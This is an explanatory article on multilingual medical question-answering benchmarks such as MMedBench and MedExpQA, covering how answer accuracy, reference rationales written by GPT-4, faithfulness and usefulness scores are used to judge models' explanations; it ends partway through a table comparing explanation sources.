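# Multilingual medical question-answering benchmarks that ask for rationales, and how the rationales are judged

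## What does asking for a rationale add to a medical exam question?

A medical question-answering benchmark is a set of exam-style questions used to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams and record only which option the model picks. A smaller group also requires the model to explain its choice, sometimes in several languages. *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these, MMedBench, which covers six languages. Requiring an explanation lets an exam question measure more, but it makes the answer much harder to mark.

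### How a benchmark scores an answer

An exam question has a stem that describes a case and asks something about it, a list of options, and a key that records the correct option. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 114 questions from a Swiss self-assessment site for medical students. In one question, a 12-year-old boy has cut the palm side of his index finger, near its base, with a pocketknife. He can still feel his fingertip and bend the finger at the knuckle, but he can't bend the middle or end joint. The stem asks what he has severed.

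- A: the tendons of the interosseous muscles (small muscles inside the hand)
- B: the tendons of the lumbrical muscles (also small muscles inside the hand)
- C: the superficial flexor tendon
- D: the deep flexor tendon
- E: both flexor tendons

Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which a model picks the correct option. It is easy to compute and leaves no room for argument about marking. However, *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing among four options scores 25%, and some newer benchmarks offer ten options for that reason.

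The bigger problem now is that the best models score close to the maximum. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, in *From Small to Large*. The best model reached 94.7%, against 87% for human experts, and the top four were too close to rank. On the Japanese national exam, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four models, with no significant difference between any two. Accuracy can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but it is little help in choosing between strong models.

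### What the score leaves out

A student who half-remembers the anatomy of the hand can still do well on the tendon question by eliminating options. Language models can also exploit the options, sometimes without seeing the question. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), a Gemini model given only the four options scored 35.6%. It scored 46.8% in medical ethics, partly because some options, such as withholding information from a patient, were easy to rule out.

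A model that sees only the options may still reach the answer legitimately, by inferring the question and then answering it. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags a question as flawed only when models solve it from the options alone and the question they inferred does not match the real one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reaches a similar view by examining what models write before they answer. This text helps distinguish shallow tricks from legitimate inferences, which the score cannot do.

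Researchers have also changed the options to see how much a score depends on them. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them altogether, the average for twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop probably overstates the dependence, because they kept every question, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a milk tooth, which nobody could answer without the list. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned a question into an open one only if its text was enough to answer it, and their best model still averaged only 63% across the exams.

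*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 93% to 84% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. Because the medical content had not changed, Bedi and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign of pattern matching. Some of the drop may be a reaction to the unusual option. Lasik and colleagues found that one small medical model, MediPhi, improved on Polish exams after the same substitution because it tended to choose "none".

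A model may also answer from memory, because these benchmarks are public and their questions may have been in its training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models the options and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest model succeeded about a quarter of the time. This at most suggests memorization, because a model can infer a question from distinctive options. Memorization also does not explain most of the score, because models still averaged 81.0% on the questions they could not reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could.

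A correct answer earns the same mark whether the model used medical knowledge, eliminated the other options or remembered the answer. A wrong answer likewise does not show whether the model lacked a fact or misused one.

### One question, four explanations

A rationale is the text a model gives to justify its answer. A reference rationale is the explanation stored in the benchmark, which graders compare with the model's own. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, so it can shape that answer, whereas a model may write its rationale after choosing. When a prompt asks for the analysis first and the answer letter last, the same text is both trace and rationale.

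The tendon question shows how an answer and its rationale can fail to match. The third row condenses the explanation Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave when Strasser and colleagues asked for one. The other rows are invented examples.

| Answer | Rationale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| E, right | The superficial tendon bends the middle joint and the deep tendon bends the end joint. The boy has lost both movements, so he has cut both tendons. | Sound |
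| E, right | The deep tendon bends the middle joint and the superficial tendon bends the end joint. The boy has lost both movements, so he has cut both tendons. | Unsound: the superficial tendon stops at the middle bone and cannot bend the end joint |
| D, wrong | The superficial tendon bends the middle joint and the deep tendon bends the end joint. Both must be impaired. The answer is the deep tendon. | Partly sound: the anatomy is correct, but the conclusion contradicts it |
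| B, wrong | The lumbrical muscles bend the middle and end joints, so the boy has cut their tendons. | Unsound: these muscles help to bend the knuckle, which the boy can still do |

Scoring by accuracy gives the first two rows full marks and the last two none, but a student would learn correct anatomy from the third row and false anatomy from the second. With English prompts, Strasser and colleagues found the third row's pattern, true facts followed by a bad inference, in 9 of Claude's 13 wrong answers and 5 of GPT-4o's 12. Accuracy completely hides errors like the one in the second row, so measuring how often they occur requires reading the rationales behind correct answers.

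Explanations can also expose a bad question. One Swiss item asked which additional vaccination a four-year-old with eczema needs, and the keyed answer was chickenpox. GPT-4o rejected that answer on the grounds that chickenpox was already on the routine schedule, which was true because the question predated a change in Swiss policy. The model then chose influenza on weak grounds, so it earned no credit either way, but its explanation helped the reviewers find that the key was outdated.

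### Resemblance, soundness and faithfulness

A benchmark with rationales needs a way to mark them, and "good" can mean at least three things.

Resemblance is how closely a rationale matches the reference. If the first row is the reference, a score that counts shared single words rates the second row as perfect, because it contains exactly the same words in a different order. A surgeon's sound explanation in different words would score lower. In zero-shot testing, a model answers questions without worked examples or extra training for the task. In fine-tuning, researchers first train the model further on example questions and answers, here with reference rationales included. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn to match the references' phrasing more closely without getting better at medicine.

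In a sound rationale, the medical facts are true and the steps support the answer. Judging this takes medical knowledge, and it helps to judge the facts and the steps separately. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to give separate ratings for reading comprehension, recall of knowledge and reasoning. By these criteria, the rationale in the second row fails on recall and the one in the third row fails on reasoning.

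A rationale is faithful if it names what the model's answer actually depended on, whether or not it is medically sound. A model could write the first row's rationale word for word but pick E because, in its training data, an option that combined two others was usually correct. Its answer would be right and its rationale would be sound and match the reference, but the rationale would be unfaithful. One way to catch this is to edit the stem so that the boy can bend the middle joint and only the end joint is stuck, which makes D the correct answer. A model that relied on the finding it cited should switch to D, while one that chose E because it combines two options will stay with E. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a related test, deleting cited findings from the question and asking it again. A rationale can also be faithful but unsound, as the second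 row's would be if the model really did rely on the swapped anatomy.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) built on earlier usage to give the distinction its standard form. It separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. A plausible explanation can also be unsound. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct, and a patient might well find the fourth row convincing.

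Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement cannot measure the faithfulness of an explanation, because people who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Gold labels cannot measure it either, because they record what should have determined the answer. A reference rationale is one of these labels, so a physician who compares a model's rationale with it can catch the swapped tendons but cannot detect that the model chose its answer because it tends to pick combined options.

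An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will misdescribe some cases. How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that current tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

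Whether an unfaithful rationale does harm depends on the reader. It doesn't harm a student revising anatomy if the text is correct. But it can mislead a doctor who takes it as evidence that the model will handle the next patient with an injured finger, because the model may have relied on the exam's answer options, which it won't have for a real patient.

### Why ask in several languages?

Unlike an option letter, a rationale is useful only to someone who can read the language it is written in. A model that does well in one language may do worse in another, even on the same questions. Across the five models that Strasser and colleagues tested, the odds of a correct answer were about a third lower in Italian than in German.

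Drug names can also differ between countries (American acetaminophen is British paracetamol), and so can guidelines. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. To find patients at high risk of fracture, the US guideline combines bone density with a calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Most multilingual medical benchmarks translate questions from one language and keep the original answer key, which works only if such differences do not matter. Exams written in each country avoid this problem, but their questions are not the same across languages.

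Regional differences in medical guidance do matter for current models. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 pairs of cases from the US and international editions of a clinical reference work, with each pair based on a point where the two editions disagree. Seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. On the international versions, an answer might mention the British emergency number but still apply American treatment criteria, giving a rationale that looks local but is unsound where the patient lives.

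However, the language of a question doesn't reliably indicate the country it comes from. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model that infers location from language. Given equivalent symptoms, it recommended the emergency room in 30% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, though it rated the severity about the same. The advice given in Japanese may suit a patient in Tokyo but could mislead a Japanese speaker in Chicago.

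This problem can be hard to see even in a question written for one country. Another Swiss item describes a two-year-old recovering from what looks like a fever-related seizure. Claude Sonnet 3.7's answer was to send him to an emergency centre, but the answer in the key is a same-day visit to the family doctor. The reviewers said that no single answer is correct internationally, because same-day appointments for children are not available everywhere. A grader would need to know the country, as well as the language, before judging Claude's rationale unsound.

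## How was MMedBench built, and what does it ask of a model?

Qiu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory built MMedBench to measure progress in multilingual medical models, including their own. They collected existing exam questions in six languages, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write an explanation for each correct answer, and had people check a sample of the explanations. Each of these steps limits what can be concluded from a score on the benchmark.

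### Five datasets for six languages

The questions come from five public datasets. MedQA supplies both the English and the Chinese questions, and the other four languages have one dataset each.

| Language | Dataset | Where the questions come from | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | MedQA | US medical licensing exam, four options | 10,178 |
| Chinese | MedQA | Chinese medical licensing exam | 27,400 |
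| Japanese | IgakuQA | Japanese medical licensing exams, 2018 to 2022 | 1,590 |
| French | FrenchMedMCQA | Exams for a specialist diploma in pharmacy, sometimes with several right options | 2,171 |
| Russian | RuMedDaNet | Medical judgement questions, recast with two options | 1,052 |
| Spanish | Head-QA | Exams for specialist posts in the Spanish healthcare system | 2,656 |

The benchmark has 53,566 questions, of which 45,048 are for training and 8,518 for testing. Chinese accounts for 61% of the training questions and Russian for 2%. *MED-COREASONER* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the training counts for each language, which add up to one fewer than the official training total.

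The number of test questions also varies by language. Qiu and colleagues kept each dataset's official split between training and test questions where there was one. IgakuQA had none, so they split it at random, leaving 199 Japanese test questions. *Hulu-Med* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,273 for English. The headline average weights every language equally, so one Japanese question counts as much as about six English ones. With only 199 questions, chance in which ones were selected can move a Japanese score of 70% by about six points in either direction.

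### Why scores in different languages are not comparable

A random guess is right half the time on a Russian question and a quarter of the time on a four-option English one. The odds can be far worse in French, because a question may have more than one right option. If one or more of five options may be right, there are 31 possible answers.

The difference is easiest to see in weak models. MEDITRON, a medical model trained on English text, scored 57.4% in Russian and 9.7% in French after Qiu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned it on MMedBench. The Russian score was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, so the gap does not show that MEDITRON was six times better at medical questions in Russian than in French.

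A simple correction measures how far a model has got from guessing to a perfect score:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

After correction for chance, GPT-4 scored higher in English (71%) than in Russian (67%) when it answered without examples. Its raw scores were 78.0% in English and 83.6% in Russian, but random guessing would score 25% in English and 50% in Russian.

Even after correcting for chance, the exams are not equally hard. A French question for trainee pharmacists and a Japanese question for trainee doctors differ in subject and difficulty as well as in language. Gao and colleagues criticize MMedBench for pooling dissimilar datasets, whereas a parallel benchmark would put the same questions in every language. MMedBench scores can therefore show that one model beats another on the same French questions, but not that a model is worse at medicine in French than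 in Russian.

### How GPT-4 wrote the reference rationales

Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question with its options and the correct choice. They told it to act as a doctor of the relevant language ("a French doctor", for instance) and to analyse the reasons for choosing that option, in 100 words and in that language. The rationales average about 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They chose GPT-4 because they believed it could outperform human experts at giving detailed explanations.

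The prompt required GPT-4 to explain why the correct option was right, but not why the others were wrong. In the tendon question about the boy with the cut finger, a reference rationale could therefore describe what the two flexor tendons do without explaining why the small muscles of the hand are not the cause. A model that ruled out those muscles would then be adding material that the reference lacks.

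GPT-4 was also given the correct answer before it wrote each justification. When Qiu and colleagues later tested it without the answers, it got only 56.6% of the French test questions right. If the training questions are about as hard, GPT-4 justified hundreds of French answers that it would not have chosen. Some of these justifications may still be sound, since seeing the correct answer can help a model find the right reason for it. But GPT-4 could also have written plausible arguments that miss the real reason.

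The procedure is weakest when the answer key is wrong. GPT-4o rejected the outdated chickenpox answer in the Swiss vaccination question because it was free to disagree with the key. MMedBench's procedure would have given GPT-4 chickenpox as the correct option and told it to justify that answer, so the reference rationale would have supported the error.

Gao and colleagues object more broadly that the rationales are retrospective, meaning that they start from the answer. A doctor with a real patient starts from the findings, keeps several possible diagnoses open and rules them out one at a time. Rationales written backwards tend to leave out that uncertainty. This matters more to a researcher who wants to use the text as a model of how to reach E than to a student who may just want to know why E is right.

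### What the human check covered

Checking every rationale would have cost too much, so Qiu and colleagues drew 200 test questions at random for each language (for Japanese, that can only mean the whole test set of 199). They shuffled the rationales and distributed them among three annotators, who marked each one as qualified or unqualified. A rationale had to meet two criteria:

- It had to agree with the correct answer in the key.
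- It had to set out the logic behind the answer and not merely repeat it.

The annotators passed 94.7% of the rationales, which left 1,136. Only these serve as references when Qiu and colleagues score a model's explanations.

Neither criterion requires the medical facts to be true. The rationale that swaps the two flexor tendons meets both, because it reaches the correct option, E, and gives a line of reasoning. An annotator who knew the anatomy might have rejected it anyway, but the instructions did not require that. Qiu and colleagues describe the check as strict verification "to ensure the correctness of contents", which is a stronger claim than the two criteria support.

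The pass rate is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 had the correct option in its prompt and needed no medical skill to agree with it. It is more surprising that about one rationale in twenty failed.

Qiu and colleagues do not make clear how much medicine the annotators knew. They call them only annotators, but they say that postgraduate medical students later ranked the models' explanations and that at least two clinicians verified the sorting of questions into 21 medical topics. Three annotators covered six languages, and the word "distributed" suggests that only one of them read each rationale. If so, there is no way to know whether a second reader would have agreed.

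Human reviewers approved 1,136 rationales, 2% of the benchmark's total. They did not review the rationales for about 7,300 test questions or any of the 45,048 in the training set. If the training rationales fail at the same rate as the reviewed sample, about 2,400 of them contradict the answer key or merely restate it. The review did not measure how many rationales contain false medical facts, so that number could be higher or lower.

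Qiu and colleagues dropped the rationales that annotators rejected and did not replace them, so the part of the benchmark that tests explanations is missing the questions that were hardest for GPT-4 to justify. With about 60 rejections, the effect on an average score is probably small.

### Two prompts, two outputs

MMedBench gives a model two tasks. To measure accuracy, Qiu and colleagues used a prompt that told GPT-4 and the other commercial models to give only the letter of the chosen option, and said that more than one might be right. To collect a rationale, they asked the question again with a prompt that required the reason before the letter. They compared the reason with the reference rationale, mainly using similarity scores.

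The accuracy score and the rationale score therefore describe different outputs. If a model correctly answers E when asked for only a letter, but chooses D when asked to explain, the accuracy score would be based on E and the rationale score on the argument for D. Even a perfect measure of soundness could not show how often a right answer comes with a wrong explanation unless researchers scored the letter and the explanation from the same output.

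The model being tested also writes its rationale before choosing an answer, whereas GPT-4 already had the correct answer when it wrote the reference. A rationale that weighs two diagnoses before settling on one may therefore resemble the reference less than one that argues for the correct option from the first sentence.

The fine-tuned models received slightly different instructions. Their accuracy prompt asked for "the best option" even though some French questions have several correct options, so the models had to learn from the training examples when to give more than one letter.

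### How accurate were the models of 2024?

Qiu and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 74.27% for GPT-4, 55.20% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and 51.47% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 average appears to be a mistake, because the model's six published language scores average 75.31%. All three results were zero-shot, as far as anyone could tell without access to the companies' training data.

Models with freely available weights did so badly zero-shot that Qiu and colleagues saw little point in comparing them that way. They first fine-tuned the models on MMedBench's training questions, adjusting either a small set of parameters or all of them. With full fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 2 (released July 2023) averaged 42.26% and Llama 3 (April 2024) averaged 62.79%.

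The best open model was their own MMed-Llama 3, at 67.75%. They built it by further training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MMedC, which contains 25.5 billion tokens of medical text in the benchmark's six languages. They described it as rivalling GPT-4, but the two models were tested under different conditions. They had also trained MMed-Llama 3 on 45,048 questions, mostly from the same exams as the test, and on explanations generated by GPT-4.

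Extra medical text did not always help. When Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3 further on only the English part of MMedC, its average after fine-tuning fell from 62.79% to 61.39%. They suspect that the model became too specialized in English, at the expense of the other languages. Text from books and websites in all six languages raised the average to 64.40%. Adding medical pages filtered from a general web collection, the least carefully selected text in MMedC, raised it to 67.75%.

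### What did training on the rationales add?

The reference rationales are also used for training, and Qiu and colleagues tested whether this helps a model choose the right option. They fine-tuned three models on the questions and answers alone, and then with the rationales included. None of these versions had additional training on MMedC.

| Model | Answers only | Answers and rationales | Gain in points |
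|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 43.33% | 45.66% | 2.33 |
| InternLM 2 | 56.17% | 58.59% | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 | 58.72% | 62.79% | 4.07 |

All three models improved, and Llama 3, the strongest, improved most. The accuracy test allowed only a letter as the answer, so the models could not have benefited from writing out their reasoning first. Training on explanations must therefore have changed which answers they chose.

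One plausible explanation is that a rationale supplies facts that an answer letter does not. For example, a paragraph on what each tendon in the hand does could help a model answer other questions about fingers, while the letter E alone would teach it very little about hands. Qiu and colleagues conclude that choosing an option and explaining it are strongly related tasks, and recommend training on both.

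However, some of the gain from rationales could come from extra training on each question. When Qiu and colleagues included rationales, they trained the model on each question twice per pass through the data, once to produce the answer letter and once to produce the explanation and the letter. Unless they lengthened the answers-only training to match, the models trained with rationales were trained on each question twice as many times.

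A gain in accuracy also does not show that the rationales are sound, because a model may still learn more from a rationale with one false statement and four true ones than from the answer letter alone. To test whether the reasoning itself matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on the original rationales and another on versions with the same facts but scrambled logic.

Gao and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to answering this question. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, within their own system to answer MMedBench's training questions without the answer key, and kept an explanation only when the final answer was correct. They call the resulting 24,468 explanations MMed-Reason. They then fine-tuned three models on the original rationales and, separately, on the new ones.

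The new explanations gave better results on average, although there were only about half as many. Average scores rose by 1.9 points for Gemma-7B, 2.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. French improved most consistently, by 5 to 8 points. Chinese scores fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their sampling, since the new set contains fewer than a third of the original Chinese questions. The largest model gained two points in Japanese, or four questions out of 199.

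These results fit the view that models learn more from explanations that reason from the question to the answer than from explanations that start with the answer and justify it. They don't isolate the effect of that difference, because the new explanations also came from a newer model with access to medical reference texts. The filter probably helped too, because it discarded questions that the system could not answer, some of which may have had wrong answer keys. It discarded about a quarter of the questions in French, compared with 5% in English. Like the human check on the original rationales, the filter tested agreement with the answer key, not the truth of each medical statement.

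### Where models stand now

MMedBench's official leaderboard includes no model from after 2024, so it is little help in judging current models. GPT-4 is still first, at 74.27%, followed by MMed-Llama 3. The leaderboard gives no rationale score for GPT-4, presumably because GPT-4 generated the reference rationales. Newer results come from researchers who used the benchmark to test their own systems.

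In January 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a best average of 75.97%, from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on the new explanations. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B reached 65.88% in their table without fine-tuning on MMedBench. The table also lists MMedLM 2, an earlier model by Qiu and colleagues, but swaps its French and Japanese scores and gives its average as 59.32%. The best version of MMedLM 2 had averaged 67.30%.

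Jiang and colleagues had already reported a higher figure in October 2025. The largest version of their Hulu-Med, a medical model that handles images as well as text, averaged 78.41% when it reasoned step by step. They labelled MMedBench "in-domain", meaning that Hulu-Med's training data included similar material. That data contained 45,048 multilingual questions, exactly the same number as MMedBench's training set. Hulu-Med had therefore been trained for this kind of test, while the commercial models in the same comparison probably had not.

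The table below compares these results with the older ones. Its averages are unweighted means of the scores for the six languages, so they differ slightly from the published averages for GPT-4 without examples and for the Qwen model.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | French | Russian | Spanish | Mean | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, letter only | 78.0 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 75.3 | Qiu and colleagues |
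| GPT-4, five examples, step by step | 90.2 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.1 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 79.4 | Qiu and colleagues |
| MMed-Llama 3, fine-tuned | 66.1 | 79.3 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 51.8 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 76.0 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 59.2 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 77.6 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Hulu-Med-32B, fine-tuned, step by step | 83.9 | 88.0 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 82.6 | 78.4 | Jiang and colleagues |
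| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned on MMed-Reason | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 82.4 | 76.2 | Gao and colleagues |

GPT-4, a model from March 2023, had the highest mean in the table when it was given five worked examples and could reason before answering. The testing conditions probably matter as much as the model, so this result doesn't show that there has been almost no progress in three years.

The English scores support this. Jiang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 scores 92.1% on MedQA but 72.0% on the English part of MMedBench, which comes from MedQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 91.2% and 72.5%. Two models are unlikely to drop about 20 points each on the same exam unless the prompt or the marking differs. GPT-4 gained 12 points in English from examples and step-by-step reasoning, so a prompt that allows only a letter as the answer could account for much of the gap.

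Small differences in the average also deserve little weight. Jiang and colleagues say that Hulu-Med-32B surpassed GPT-4 even without step-by-step reasoning, by 75.13% to 74.27%. But GPT-4's corrected average is 75.31%, which puts it slightly ahead.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that current models would score considerably higher on MMedBench than the high-seventies average in the table. *HealMed* (2026) tested models zero-shot on multiple-choice medical questions in nine languages, including some questions from MedQA and Head-QA. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash both averaged about 92%, though these are not MMedBench scores and the mix of languages is different.

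French may be the exception. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 60% in French, while the two recent fine-tuned models exceeded 70%. The fine-tuned models may have learned pharmacy from their training, or only how often French questions have more than one correct option. Step-by-step reasoning raised Hulu-Med-32B's French score from 59.7% to 71.4%, but GPT-4 scored slightly lower in French with reasoning and examples than without them.

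## Who should write the reference, and can a rationale be judged by its usefulness?

Doctors could write the reference rationales instead of GPT-4. MedExpQA, a benchmark from the University of the Basque Country, uses explanations that Spanish doctors wrote for candidates preparing for a national exam. In *MedExpQA*, Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri (2024) gave these explanations to models and measured how many more questions the models then got right, instead of comparing the models' own explanations with them. Their method suggests that a rationale could also be judged by how much it helps a reader find the correct answer.

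### What the Spanish doctors wrote

Every year the Spanish Ministry of Health publishes the exam that doctors sit to enter specialist training, and its answer key. Volunteer doctors in a project called CasiMedicos then explain the answers online. Researchers collected 622 of these questions with their explanations, machine-translated them into English, French and Italian, and revised the translations by hand. *HiTZ@Antidote* (2023), an early description of the collection, stresses that the explanations include arguments for and against the options, which earlier medical exam datasets lacked.

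One question describes a 30-year-old man with raised purplish spots on his shins and blood in his urine, and asks which of five statements about his likely disease is false. The doctor explaining the answer identifies a kidney disease caused by deposits of an antibody, IgA, and goes through the statements one at a time. The false one is that patients often lose very large amounts of protein in their urine. The doctor concedes that this happens in rare cases, but says the exam doesn't ask about those. The doctor doubted another statement at first, and checked the literature before accepting it.

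Few of the explanations are this thorough. Alonso and colleagues found that 26.7% cover every option and 20.5% discuss only the correct one. About 5% never explicitly explain the correct answer. The Spanish texts run from 9 to 982 tokens. One psychiatry resident called a question simple and wished the exam's psychiatry questions were more thought-provoking, but gave almost no medical reason for the answer. Unlike a textbook, the explanations don't always get a second review.

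MedExpQA contains what a grader would need to judge a rationale, but it scores only answers. The model has to write out its chosen option, yet accuracy depends on a single character, the option number. Alonso and colleagues leave the scoring of generated explanations to future work and warn that it may pose new problems.

### Labelling the parts of an argument

Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024), in *CasiMedicos-Arg*, added a layer of labels to the same explanations. Their annotators marked two main kinds of statement:

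- A premise is an observation about the patient, such as "the boy cannot bend the end joint of his finger".
- A claim is a conclusion, such as "the boy has cut both tendons", or a piece of general medical knowledge, such as "the deep tendon bends the end joint".

They also marked which statements support or attack each other. To attack a statement is to contradict it or argue that it is irrelevant. For example, a doctor might attack the option "lumbrical tendons" by pointing out that the boy can still bend his knuckle.

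The annotators labelled 558 cases in English and left out 64. Some of those had no explanation. In others, the question asked for the wrong diagnosis or treatment, so the doctor's evidence attacked the keyed answer instead of supporting it. The labelled questions and explanations contain 5,021 claims, 2,313 premises, 2,431 support relations and 1,106 attacks. On a sample of 100 cases, the annotators agreed well about which words belonged to a claim or a premise (0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about where each began and ended (0.77 and 0.66). Software then transferred the labels to the other three languages, and native speakers corrected them.

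The explanations contain 3,003 claims and only 470 premises, or about six claims and fewer than one premise per explanation. Doctors often leave out the patient's findings because the reader has just seen them. One wrote only that all the symptoms fit the picture. Such an explanation is fine for a final-year student, but it is a poor reference for judging other rationales because it may not record which finding should have settled the question.

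The labels also describe an argument's form, not its truth. The rationale that swaps the two flexor tendons has the same structure of premises, claims and support relations as the sound one. A program could use such labels to check whether a model had argued against each wrong option, but not whether the arguments were good. Sviridova and colleagues tested only whether models could find the claims and premises. They call evaluating generated explanations a crucial unsolved issue.

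### What happens when a model reads the explanation?

In *MedExpQA* (2024), Alonso and colleagues tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, and a medical version of each, all from 2023 or early 2024. The models answered 125 test questions in each of the four languages, with different kinds of help. The table below gives their accuracy, averaged over models and languages. For the last column, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the benchmark's training questions.

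| Text supplied with the question | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 57.7% |
| 7 retrieved passages | 37.9% | 55.4% |
| Up to 32 retrieved passages | 37.6% | 54.4% |
| Doctor's explanation, wrong options only | 47.4% | 72.1% |
| Doctor's explanation, references to the options hidden | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Doctor's full explanation | 82.2% | 91.7% |

Providing the doctors' full explanations more than doubled the models' zero-shot accuracy. But doctors often state the answer outright, in phrases such as "this option is false", and a model can follow such phrases without using any medical knowledge. Alonso and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 blank out the phrases that pointed to right or wrong options and leave the reasons in place, to see how much the medical content helped on its own.

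In the zero-shot setting, the full explanation added 46.6 points and the version with hidden references added 36.8. The explicit references therefore account for about 10 points, or a fifth of the gain. After fine-tuning, they account for 8 of the 34 points gained.

These figures probably understate the leakage, because the masking was imperfect. GPT-4 scored 0.85 out of 1 on a check of 80 texts. In the published example, the kidney question, the masked explanation still describes three of the five statements as true. Since the correct answer is the false statement, a model can narrow the choice to two without any medical knowledge.

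Even perfect masking would not remove every clue. A doctor usually writes most about the correct option, so a model could pick the option whose words appear most often in the rationale. A false rationale that uses the same words could test for this. If the rationale with the swapped tendons raised accuracy as much as the sound one, the model would not be relying on the anatomy.

The result for wrong options is also hard to interpret. It was meant to show whether a model can find the answer by elimination, but a fifth of the explanations discuss only the correct option, so removing that part leaves no text. Some of the gap between 47.4% and 72.4% is therefore due to missing text.

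The retrieved passages came from research abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia. They hardly helped, and at most five of the 64 comparisons with unaided models were statistically significant. Alonso and colleagues conclude that medical retrieval has a lot of room for improvement. But retrieval was at a disadvantage to the doctors, who wrote about these exact questions with the answers already published, whereas the search software had only the question and its options. The passages were also in English even when the question was in Italian.

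### Turning usefulness into a score

The simplest measure of usefulness is a subtraction:

usefulness = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

*REV* (2022) describes two measures of a rationale's usefulness. "Rationale quality" compares how often a second model reaches the benchmark's answer with and without the rationale, but doesn't adjust for rationales that give away the answer. "Leakage-adjusted simulatability" measures whether the rationale helps the second model predict the first model's answer, right or wrong. It separates rationales that give away the answer from those that don't, and weights the two groups equally.

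Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak the answer and raise accuracy by 50 points, while the other 10 raise it by 5. A plain average gives a usefulness of 45.5 points. Weighting the two groups equally lowers this to 27.5, but most of it still comes from leaks.

*RORA* (2024) tries to remove the effect of leaks. It identifies words that may give away the answer, creates altered training examples, and trains the evaluating model to ignore those words. On three question-answering datasets, it handled leaks better than earlier measures. Medical explanations may be harder, because the disease they discuss is often also the answer, and it is difficult to explain why a patient has appendicitis without mentioning appendicitis.

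### Do clinicians prefer the explanations that help models?

In *Ranking Over Scoring*, De la Iglesia, Goenaga and colleagues (2025) compared the usefulness of explanations with clinicians' preferences, using the English version of CasiMedicos. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the medical model OpenBioLLM each wrote explanations without seeing the correct answers. The researchers edited the doctors' explanations to remove statements that identified the answer. They then trained a small language model to answer each question when given an explanation, one version with doctors' explanations and another with explanations written by models.

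| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy after training on doctors' text | Accuracy after training on models' text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's explanation | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| Doctor's explanation | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3's explanation | 65.8% | 65.0% |
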